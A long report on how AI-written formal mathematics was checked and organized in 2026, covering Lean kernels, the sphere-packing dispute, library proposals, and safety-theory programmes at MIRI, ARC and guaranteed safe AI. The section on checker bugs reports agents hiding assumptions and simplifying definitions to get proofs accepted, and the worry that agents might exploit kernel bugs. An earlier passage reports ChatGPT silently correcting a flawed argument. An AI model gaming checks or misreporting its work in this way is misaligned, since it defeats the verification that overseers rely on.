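Only one function extends this sum smoothly to all the other complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. In Mathlib, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because ζ has no sensible value there, although Mathlib's function returns a value for convenience.

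The statement is short, but `riemannZeta`, the name it uses for the zeta function, stands for a lot of mathematics, and a mistake there would change the meaning of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the definition and the statement more than a year before anyone had a proof. They also used the definition to prove facts that mathematicians already knew about the zeta function:

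- ζ(2) equals π²/6.
- ζ(s) equals a certain product over all the primes when the real part of s is above 1.
- A formula relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s).
- ζ has no zeros with real part 1 or more.

A wrong definition would very probably have made one of these theorems false. Only one function extends the sum smoothly, so theorems like these can show that the definition is right, even to someone who never reads it.

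Alpöge released the proof on November 20. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted the results of checks as they finished. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the position at 22:05 UTC that evening:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors, finished at 16:43 |
| Recheck every file with Lean's own kernel | Accepted at about 18:17 |
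| nanoda, an independent kernel | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Compare the statements with the challenge, using con-leche | All five theorems matched, also at 21:19 |
| lean4lean, another kernel | Accepted at about 21:55 |
| Comparator, from start to finish | Still running |

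The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four related results, including its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. Sutherland also confirmed that the compiled copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so the statement was the one experts had vetted.

A few checks needed a second attempt. The version of con-leche that ships with Lean could not process the proof because it did not support one of the proof's constructions, so Sutherland used a newer version. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

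Claude had found the proof, and Sutherland also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check it, so it was important that other people could repeat the checks. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes, and anyone with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory could check it. By the next afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. The Lean and Mathlib communities then went through each of Buzzard's four questions and certified the result. By then, a check with comparator had also shown that the theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.

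Deciding that the proof was finished went quickly because the 17 million lines affected only the questions that computers can answer. The first question concerned a statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined before anyone had a proof to defend. If the proof had come with its own definition of the zeta function, someone would have had to study that definition or prove that it agreed with Mathlib's. Fixing the statement in advance also prevents a prover from changing the theorem, even innocently, to fit the proof. The certificate covers only correctness. Explaining the ideas remained a separate job, even after a much shorter version appeared a few days later.

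### OpenAI's 722 papers

Most of the theorems in OpenAI's October release had no previously vetted statement. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and OpenAI promised to add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

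The first withdrawals came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three to a sign error in one manuscript, which invalidated a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for formalization, because more than half of the papers had none and a single error could easily have landed among them by chance. A better argument for formalization is that Lean's kernel rejects a proof whose steps depend on a wrong sign.

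In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other papers that had needed repairs by October 10. They consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people still had not systematically checked the papers against his four questions, though he had no reason to expect failures.

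For the 38 or so results whose Lean code does not state the main theorem, the first question would at least show how much the code covers. One of these papers proves in full Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement", but someone who only saw that the paper came with Lean code would probably assume that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

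### When the paper and the code disagree

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a "proof" with the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 the wrong version equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the right factorization without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

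Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in another OpenAI release, the proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution to an auxiliary equation using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean code requires m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Lean confirms the final theorem, and the researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

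They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so software can still find many mismatches in practice. When they asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in that lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants the final theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the middle of the paper should take the Lean version, because that is the one Lean checked.

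*The Footprint Moved* gives a rough idea of which of the four questions cause trouble in practice. It describes how the website Artificial Wasteland used the questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. None of these faults was in a proof, so running more kernels would not have found them. One website is a tiny sample, and its owners have since fixed the problems.

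### Bugs in the checkers

Until 2026, people had found very few bugs in Lean's kernel that could make it accept a false theorem. Then on July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in the kernel.

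According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), another user isolated and reported the bug on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Independent checkers therefore have to be kept up to date to be much use.

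AI models' new skill at finding such bugs was one reason for concern in 2026. Another, according to Breitner, who works on Lean, was that agents were writing larger proofs, and people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He considers this worry theoretical because he has not seen an agent try this without being asked. But agents on the textbook projects did hide assumptions and simplify definitions to get their work accepted, so it seems reasonable to guard against agents exploiting bugs too.

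Lean's developers first looked for more bugs. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped them audit the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, which found several. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda had caught every one.

That result bears on an objection from Larry Paulson, one of Isabelle's leading figures. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), published two days before de Moura reported on the audit, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing whole proofs so that other programs can recheck them to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He prefers a design in which only the kernel can create theorems, so the proofs need not be kept. The audit suggests that independent rechecking usually does work, though the auditors were looking for bugs,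 which is different from catching a false proof that someone believed. Paulson is right that storing proofs can take a lot of memory, as the 62-gigabyte export of the Riemann proof shows.

The developers also encouraged people to write more checkers, and a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36. A false proof would have to pass every checker that someone runs on it, and checkers written separately are less likely to share a bug.

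### Checkers that come with a proof

Agreement among many checkers is only evidence that they are right. Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In late July he began with a more modest idea, a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it went. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

Con-leche, which came out of this work, needs no such bookkeeping because its proof covers every possible run in advance. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a "model" in set theory. Roughly, this means that we can interpret every Lean expression as a set so that all the accepted theorems are true. No such interpretation makes 0 = 1 true,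 so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The argument assumes, as most mathematicians do, that set theory is free of contradictions. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

As with seL4, a proof about the source code does not cover the compiler. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. It makes sense to run both programs because they depend on different compilers, which are very unlikely to have the same bug.

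This arrangement is somewhat circular. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and Claude both wrote con-leche and found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, and it is a good reason to keep running checkers that other people wrote separately, such as nanoda.

Library size is likely to be the next problem. De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines and says the current approach to external checking will not scale that far. The Lean FRO is working on more compact exports and on incremental checking, which avoids rechecking everything after each change.

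### Definitions that nobody has read

Stating the classification of the finite simple groups takes many more new definitions than stating the Riemann hypothesis. The file containing Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have yet. When Buzzard wrote his post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it.

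The proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group actually described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were too broad and included groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake. Extra theorems can help catch this second kind of mistake, for example by showing that each group on the list is simple and has the expected number of elements.

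Such tests depend on someone knowing in advance what the definition should imply. Loeffler and Stoll could draw on more than 150 years of results about the zeta function, and group theorists have studied the sporadic groups for decades. Safety theory has no comparable set of agreed facts for testing a new definition of "agent" or "explanation". Researchers can list cases that the definition should include or exclude and prove that it classifies them correctly, but specialists would still have to agree on the list.

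## 2026: whether machine-written mathematics can be used

A proof can pass every proof-checking kernel and still be no help to anyone who wants to build on it. In 2026 mathematicians argued about how much this matters. The argument started when a start-up's AI took five days to finish formalizing a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, which a team had been working on for almost two years.

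### Two years and five days

In eight dimensions, the densest packing of equal balls fills π⁴/384 of space, or about 25%. Maryna Viazovska proved this in 2016, using a 2003 result of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. They had shown that one suitable function f can rule out every packing above a certain density. The function must be smooth and die away quickly, and it must never be positive at distance 1 or more from the origin. Its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, must never be negative. If a nonzero function meets these conditions, no packing can be denser than

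f(0)/f̂(0) × the volume of a ball of radius 1/2.

In eight dimensions that volume is π⁴/6144, so the bound matches the best known packing if f(0) is 16 times f̂(0). Viazovska found a function with exactly this ratio and received a Fields Medal in 2022.

In early 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne, began to formalize the proof in Lean. The Sphere Packing Project wrote a blueprint, began accepting volunteers in June 2025 and later held weekly online sessions. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a proof that others could read, maintain and reuse. Much of the work went into definitions. For example, Viazovska's function involves integrals along paths in the complex plane. The exact path makes no difference on paper, but the team chose paths with horizontal and vertical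 sides because Mathlib already had the theorem they needed for rectangles.

The team welcomed help from AI companies. In the fall of 2025 one of them, Math, Inc., reported that its AI, Gauss, had filled 30 placeholders, including an integral that had held the team up for months. The company then stopped writing to the team. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. explains in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that the company concentrated on improving Gauss because it was too small to work on the project at the same time. On January 30, 2026, the company's chief executive met Hariharan and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and learned that Gauss had already done so.

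Hariharan's team had planned for a student to do part of the remaining work as an undergraduate thesis. In *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, Avigad (2026) recalls Hariharan arriving at his office looking pale. Members of the Lean community worried that the company would present the proof as a success for AI alone, although Gauss had started from nearly two years of planning and code, mostly by early-career researchers. The team checked that Gauss had not altered any definitions or added axioms, then announced the result jointly with the company. Poiroux later admitted that "in the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences".

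Math, Inc.'s own account, *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), gives the team a good deal of credit. It also reports that the team expected the 8-dimensional case to take another six months with existing tools, and that Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks with only the original paper as input. So Gauss did not always need a blueprint, though by then it had a finished proof of the closely related 8-dimensional case.

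### Correct code that the team threw away

Gauss increased the eight-dimensional project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a cleanup pass reduced it to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof had been easier than cleaning it up. They and other Lean users described several faults:

- **Definitions without supporting lemmas.** In Hariharan's *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), a chat thread, Chris Birkbeck used another AI to count 161 new definitions. Most seemed to have no lemmas about them. One simply named the set of complex numbers with positive real part. Buzzard pointed out that such names can make proofs harder, because people have to unfold the definition before they can prove anything about it.
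- **Definitions that are too narrow.** Gauss defined the "width" of a certain kind of point for groups of 2-by-2 integer matrices. Mathlib already had a version for real matrices, which covers more cases.
- **Uneven proofs.** Some ran to hundreds of lines, which makes them slow to compile and hard to maintain. Other lemmas proved trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of results already in Mathlib.

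In the spring the team still planned to clean up Gauss's code and merge it. By August, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) presented the project as a case of "canonising a verification", a separate job from verifying. In October Avigad and colleagues reported that the cleanup was more trouble than it was worth, and that the team did better to discard the code and write its own, still with ample help from AI. They accuse Math, Inc. of trying to "hijack" the project, and think its code contributed nothing to mathematics beyond a demonstration of the technology.

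"Nothing" seems a little strong. Before January the team had no formal proof of a step in which a path touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined. Gauss supplied one, and in April the team hoped to generalize it, so code can show people a route that works even if they discard the code itself.

Both sides agree, though, that organizing, integrating and maintaining formal mathematics is difficult. Math, Inc. wrote in its announcement that this would be harder than producing the mathematics.

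### The case against formalizing everything at once

Avigad and colleagues argue that formal proofs of the sphere-packing theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem add little certainty, because nobody seriously doubted either result. Any value they have must come from what people do with them afterward, such as generalizing the theorem, connecting it to another field or finding a better definition, and code that nobody can work with doesn't help with any of these.

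They go further and argue that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none. Besides wasting money, it could discourage people from doing the job properly and disrupt the customs that research depends on, and the damage might be hard to repair. The student who lost a thesis topic is a small example. But two good formalization projects, the sphere-packing team's and Buzzard's on Fermat, continued after a quick formalization appeared. Both already had committed leaders, and Buzzard had a grant. Someone choosing a new topic might well avoid one that an AI has already "done", as graduate students avoided foliations after Thurston.

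The seven authors do want a coordinated effort to use AI to formalize nearly all mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Researchers would then work at the frontier with AIs that write formal proofs as they go and drop any line of reasoning that Lean rejects. The formal library must already contain the background this research needs, so the authors want it to be comprehensive and well made. They invite the AI companies to help, and cite OpenAI's earlier result on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the density of the zeta function's zeros as good examples to follow. They say both results added to understanding and other mathematicians built on them.

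A month earlier, 25 Fields Medal winners had made a broader complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The proxy worked reasonably well when solving a famous problem required somebody to understand something new, but a machine-written proof can settle the problem before anyone gains that understanding.

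### When correctness is enough

The argument about known theorems doesn't apply to results that people have reason to doubt. In *How to Build a Formal Mathematical Library*, Farmer generally puts communication ahead of certification, because most people who use mathematics care more about ideas than about formal proof. He makes an exception for mathematics that is highly complex, poorly understood (often because it is new) or the basis of a critical application.

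OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is complex and new. Avigad and colleagues find the written version mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean code leaves them little doubt that the result is correct. They still call the code a mixed blessing, partly because of disputes over credit. But knowing that the theorem is true is very useful to someone deciding whether to work on a related problem.

This kind of certainty has become easy to get. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) lists seven formalizations that he and his collaborators completed in two or three weeks. One took a day or two and 87,000 lines, and formalizes a new paper showing that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution cannot be improved in a particular way. Together the seven come to more than 2.3 million lines, more than Mathlib had by October 2025.

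Armstrong has one agent plan the project and manage up to twelve others. It writes the most important statements in Lean first and freezes them so the others cannot change them. A very cheap model then writes most of the proofs and gets about 80% of the work right, and stronger models repair the rest. An author can use such code to check a paper before publishing it, even if nobody reuses the code. Most safety theory is new and has few readers, so it would probably benefit from this kind of checking.

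The size of a machine-written proof also matters less if someone can shorten it later, and the length of the first version is evidently a poor guide to how much code the theorem needs. Five days after Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 76,000-line version appeared. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed both versions. Math, Inc. also had Gauss revise its code for the two sphere-packing theorems, which shrank from 500,000 lines at its peak to about 200,000.

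A shorter proof is easier to study and recheck, but it can still have narrow definitions and missing lemmas, which the sphere-packing team complained about at least as much as length. Explaining the ideas may also remain harder than checking them. Farmer expects AI to be much better at formalizing ordinary proofs than at explaining formal proofs to people, because an explanation has to suit its audience.

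### A library built for reuse

Axiom's Lean version of the Stacks Project is the most ambitious attempt to make machine-written mathematics useful to others. Axiom released it on November 4, 2026, and describes it as the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics. Its 16 million lines cover the entire Stacks textbook, which is roughly 7,500 pages long. Every item in the Lean code links to one of the textbook's permanent tags, so a reader can move from a formal definition to the explanation mathematicians already know.

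The case for building the Stacks code is that modern algebraic geometry had been very hard to formalize one paper at a time. A recent proof may depend on a long chain of results about rings, sheaves and cohomology. Most of that background existed only on paper, so each new project would have had to formalize it first. Axiom contrasts the Stacks code with its classification of the finite simple groups, which leads to one theorem, whereas the Stacks code is supposed to be valuable for its thousands of definitions and lemmas.

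Axiom also had an unusually good source. The textbook's contributors had already chosen the definitions and recorded the dependencies, so Axiom's agents had to make fewer of the decisions that agents tend to make badly. But the agents still had to choose how to write each definition in Lean. Users will find out whether the Lean definitions are general enough and have enough supporting lemmas only when they try to prove something new with them.

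### Who has reused machine-written code

Axiom's library had been public for only a month by early December, so it was too soon to expect much outside work to depend on it. There is little evidence from other projects, and it is mixed.

The clearest cases of reuse involve AI teams building on earlier projects. Axiom's agents started the classification from an earlier project's code, and Anthropic's thousand agents started with lemmas from the August Fermat run, though that was reuse within one company. Mathematicians did build on the zeta-function result that Avigad and colleagues praise, but they could have done so without importing its code.

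Groups have also duplicated work. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a formal proof based on a 2007 monograph by John Morgan and Gang Tian. Ziyang Qin, Bennett Chow and three others independently announced a formalization of the same theorem, with neither group working from the other's proof. Two proofs give some extra assurance, but a common library might have let the second group spend its time on something else.

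If most future users are agents, people's standards may not be the right ones. Birkbeck joked in the sphere-packing thread that an AI may not mind unfolding definitions all the time. He has a point, since agents can search and read code much faster than people. But bad definitions also cause trouble for agents, as they did when Gloeckle and colleagues had agents formalize a combinatorics textbook.

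Some machine-written mathematics can be useful without anyone importing its theorems. The Lean FRO's latest roadmap describes Hex, a family of libraries for computational algebra. People write the specifications, and AI agents write the programs and the proofs that the programs meet those specifications. The Lean FRO reports that the programs are already competitive with the best unverified ones. A user can run such a program without reading its proof, much as people use seL4 without reading its proof.

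### A store of true results

By February 2026 the Lean community was discussing where AI-written code should go if Mathlib's reviewers could not review it all. In a thread with Commelin and colleagues about what Mathlib should accept, a participant argued that AI code always looks useful and polished, so it must be tested through real use in projects that depend on Mathlib before Mathlib accepts it. In another thread, Birkbeck imagined a "mathlib beta", in which AI would try out definitions quickly and people would adopt the ones that worked.

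Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, two of the seven authors with Avigad, drafted a very permissive arrangement called "merely true". *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post, reproduces the proposal:

1. Any identifiable person or organization can get an approved account. Anonymous accounts cannot contribute.
2. Software accepts a contribution if it compiles without `sorry` or new axioms. Nobody reviews it by hand.
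3. Contributors may rewrite or delete one another's work. People who vandalize it or fight over edits face longer and longer suspensions.
4. When Mathlib moves to a new version of Lean, the maintainers save a copy of the old library and delete every file that no longer compiles. Agents can then repair the files and restore them.

This would take almost no human time, which is its main attraction, but it guarantees very little. The software would accept the empty version of Euclid's theorem, with "implies" in place of "and", as well as the real one. The library could also acquire ten definitions of the same object. The blog post also warns that large parts of the library could vanish at each update, and suggests replacing a broken proof with `sorry` so that the statement survives.

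The same author suggests accepting a rewrite only if it lowers a numerical score, to prevent fights over edits. One possible score adds the logarithms of the total length of the code, the number of linter warnings, the compile time and the sum of the squares of the proofs' lengths. The squares penalize long proofs. One proof of 100 symbols adds 10,000 to the sum, while ten proofs of 10 symbols each add only 1,000 in total. This score could flag Gauss's longest proofs, but an overly narrow definition would hardly affect it. The author expects the best-scoring library to look strange in unforeseen ways, and expects that people would have to keep adjusting the score.

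### People plan, agents write and review

Tau Ceti, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating, gives people more control. Mathematicians write roadmaps for areas such as partial differential equations and reductive algebraic groups, and other people review them. AI agents write all the Lean code. Other agents use published rubrics, which people write and revise, to check it for unfaithful or vacuous statements, duplication, poor names and insufficient generality. A contribution can add at most 3,000 lines, which keeps each review manageable.

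The organizers want Tau Ceti's code to be correct and reusable, but they do not expect it to match Mathlib for clarity or elegance. They follow Mathlib's design decisions. They won't submit Tau Ceti's code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may take and improve any of it. When Mathlib changes, agents have to repair Tau Ceti before it moves to the new version, so an update should not simply delete results.

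Lean Pool's *lean-pool* offers something between the two. It collects finished projects, whether people or AIs wrote them, and keeps them working with the latest Mathlib. It has 406 projects and 14.9 million lines of code, most of them in projects that don't depend on one another.

| | "Merely true" | Lean Pool | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the material | Any approved contributor | Authors of finished projects | People who write roadmaps |
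| Who reviews it | Nobody, only automatic checks | Automatic checks, then an AI that judges fit and significance | AI reviewers, using rubrics that people write |
| What happens when Mathlib changes | Broken files disappear until someone repairs them | Lean Pool keeps projects up to date | Agents repair the library before it moves to the new version |
| Relation between parts | Not specified | Mostly independent | One connected library |

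Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that readers who aren't Lean experts have trouble telling whether a repository proves what its authors claim. A fourth project, the Palomar registry, therefore records the exact statement, the result of checking the proof and the reviewers' comments, but doesn't maintain code.

There are early signs that others can use Tau Ceti. The *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists two packages that depend on it. Lean Pool also depends on Tau Ceti, and tells contributors to import Tau Ceti's files instead of copying them. This use is modest, but it is the kind Avigad and colleagues are asking for.

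Tau Ceti also has rules that might have prevented some of the trouble over sphere packing. Contributors register what they intend to work on, and agents avoid tasks that others have claimed. The organizers will keep recent research results out of the roadmaps if someone else credibly plans to formalize them. They promise to delete material if it gets in the way of a student's project. But they won't wait for others to formalize standard background theory, because they want it available quickly and think a merely reusable version leaves room for a better one.

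The weak point is the AI review. The agent that Xie and colleagues tested on old Mathlib contributions approved nearly all of them. Tau Ceti instructs its AI reviewers to be adversarial, and newer models may judge better, but somebody needs to measure whether these reviews are more reliable. The organizers are building a system in which people and AIs compare the quality of reviews.

Tau Ceti's organizers also accept that nobody should trust an AI's definitions at first. They plan to prove many further theorems with each definition and connect it to other parts of mathematics, so that any errors in it eventually show up. Agents can write those theorems quickly, but choosing ones that would expose an error takes expertise, so the project needs roadmap authors with deep knowledge of each subject. For now, contributors pay for the computing used to produce the code they submit. This favors people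 with money, and the organizers say they don't yet know how to fix that.

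## 2000 to 2026: how safety theory has been organized so far

The people who write Tau Ceti's roadmaps can choose from mathematics whose definitions were settled long ago. Researchers in safety theory have usually had to find the definitions first. Four programmes have organized this work in very different ways. One was a small in-house team, another a research group with a single agenda, the third a government agency that commissioned the parts of one design, and the fourth a fund that gives grants across many fields.

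### MIRI: a small team with its own questions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, dates from 2000. According to a reader's comment on its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI's founders originally wanted to bring about superhuman AI and were not worried about whether it would be friendly. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, it mainly built communities of people concerned about existential risk from about 2006 to 2012. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to reason well and pursue goals. From 2017 to 2020 most of its effort went into more engineering-heavy research, and it now puts policy and communications first.

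The best-known result of agent foundations is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. If nobody has computed the trillion-trillionth digit of π, 10% seems like a sensible probability that it is a 7. But standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the digit follows logically from the definition of π. Garrabrant's team treated probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a claim pays $1 if someone proves the claim. A method of setting prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The team proved that such a method exists. If the digits look random to every efficient strategy, the method's prices settle near 10% long before it can compute the digits. The method is far too slow to run in practice.

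Most of the people who built on this work seem to have come from the same small community. MIRI kept much of its 2017–2020 research private, so outsiders could not build on it. The researchers judged progress mainly by whether a concept had become less confusing, which is a reasonable standard for early work but hard for anyone else to apply.

MIRI turned away from this research because it had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now argues for an "off-switch" for frontier AI development. In the same newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Two months later, one of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that the team had been eliminated and that he had not yet found funding. The decision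 process and the later search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year.

The team lost its place at MIRI because managers changed their minds about what was urgent. MIRI had reserves for about two years at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024), and no one had shown that the theory was wrong. The same could happen to any line of research that only one organization supports.

### ARC: one agenda and precise conjectures

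The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first became known for a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives an example in which an AI predicts what a security camera will show, and a burglar tampers with the camera. The AI may predict footage in which everything looks fine, even though it has in some sense worked out that the footage is false.

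In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. ARC's researchers had to judge the entries themselves, mostly by looking for a situation in which each proposal would fail. *My Trip*, a visitor's account, says the question made sense philosophically but describes having trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

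ARC has since moved to a question that is easier to test. *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate it at least as well. Such an algorithm works from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples.

For example, one very small network takes two random numbers x and y, each drawn independently from the standard bell curve, and outputs 3x + 4y if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Running it on 10,000 random inputs gives the average output to within about 0.03. But the weights show that 3x + 4y follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.995.

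Structure helps even more with rare events. The output exceeds 23.8 about once in a million inputs, so 10,000 samples would almost always miss such an output, while the bell curve gives the probability directly. The principle matters for safety because the behavior people worry about may be too rare to show up in tests.

Real networks have many layers, and after the first layer the signals no longer follow such a simple curve. ARC has made some progress anyway. Its methods beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, and ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems involving products of random quantities. It has also started a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms for simple networks with random weights. Anyone can score an entry by comparing its estimate with one from a very large sample, so the contest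 needs much less expert judgment than the 2022 prizes did.

Another of ARC's conjectures is about when a surprising fact needs an explanation. One example involves a circuit that maps each 30-bit string to a different 30-bit string. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the mapping is random, each of those has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going to an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should do so. It would be an absurd coincidence if none did, unless something about the circuit's structure prevented it.

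ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, stated for strings of 3n bits and n zeros, is that a fast checking program exists with two properties:

- For every circuit that has this strange property, there is a short explanation that the program accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that the program accepts.

An explanation only has to identify a kind of structure that random circuits almost never have. It doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property. This is a precise version of the hope that people can always find a reason for a neural network's surprising behavior.

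An exact statement also makes it easier for outsiders to contribute. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work full-time on ARC's agenda, and it lists a paper by John Dunbar that builds on the conjecture. Dunbar and Scott Aaronson worked out which randomly initialized neural networks behave enough like random functions to replace the conjecture's circuits. In a recent account of its research, ARC also describes a useful cycle within the group, in which researchers drew concrete problems from the sampling principle and progress on those problems clarified the larger goal.

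It is much less clear that any of this will work for trained networks. David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* lists many difficulties, including how a search for explanations could make the right trade-offs, such as when to record facts separately and when to look for a general rule. A reply in the discussion compares this to ordinary training, which often finds the underlying theory when a network doesn't have room to memorize separately that apples fall and that pears fall, though this might have seemed unlikely in advance. The comparison is a reason for hope but doesn't provide a method. ARC's executive director plans to spend six months testing how far the agenda can go, and expects the group to grow quickly (*Returning to ARC*).

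### Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed a more ambitious use of proof. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls for three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable
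- a verifier, which produces a proof that people can check that the system meets the specification, according to the world model

Consider a robot in a corridor with positions 0 to 10. There is a charging dock at 0, where the robot stops, and a hole at 10. The robot starts at position 1 and each second moves one step left or right with equal probability. The specification is that its chance of ever falling into the hole should be at most 10%.

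Each position k gets the score k/10. The score is never negative, it is 1 at the hole, and on average it doesn't change from one step to the next, because (k − 1)/10 and (k + 1)/10 average to k/10. By a standard theorem about scores with these properties, the chance of ever reaching the hole is at most the starting score, which here is 1/10. The score is a certificate that an untrusted program could search for, as with CompCert's register assignments, because checking a score only requires looking at single steps.

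If the floor slopes slightly and the robot moves toward the hole 60% of the time, its chance of falling in is about 34%. The proof is still correct for a level floor, but it doesn't apply to this robot.

The main criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that the world model and the specification are the hard parts for anything more complicated than a corridor. Nathan Labenz raised this with Dalrymple in July 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Alignment with Awakening*). Labenz said he could never see how to become confident enough in a world model to rely on it, and felt he was passing his uncertainty "from one place to another".

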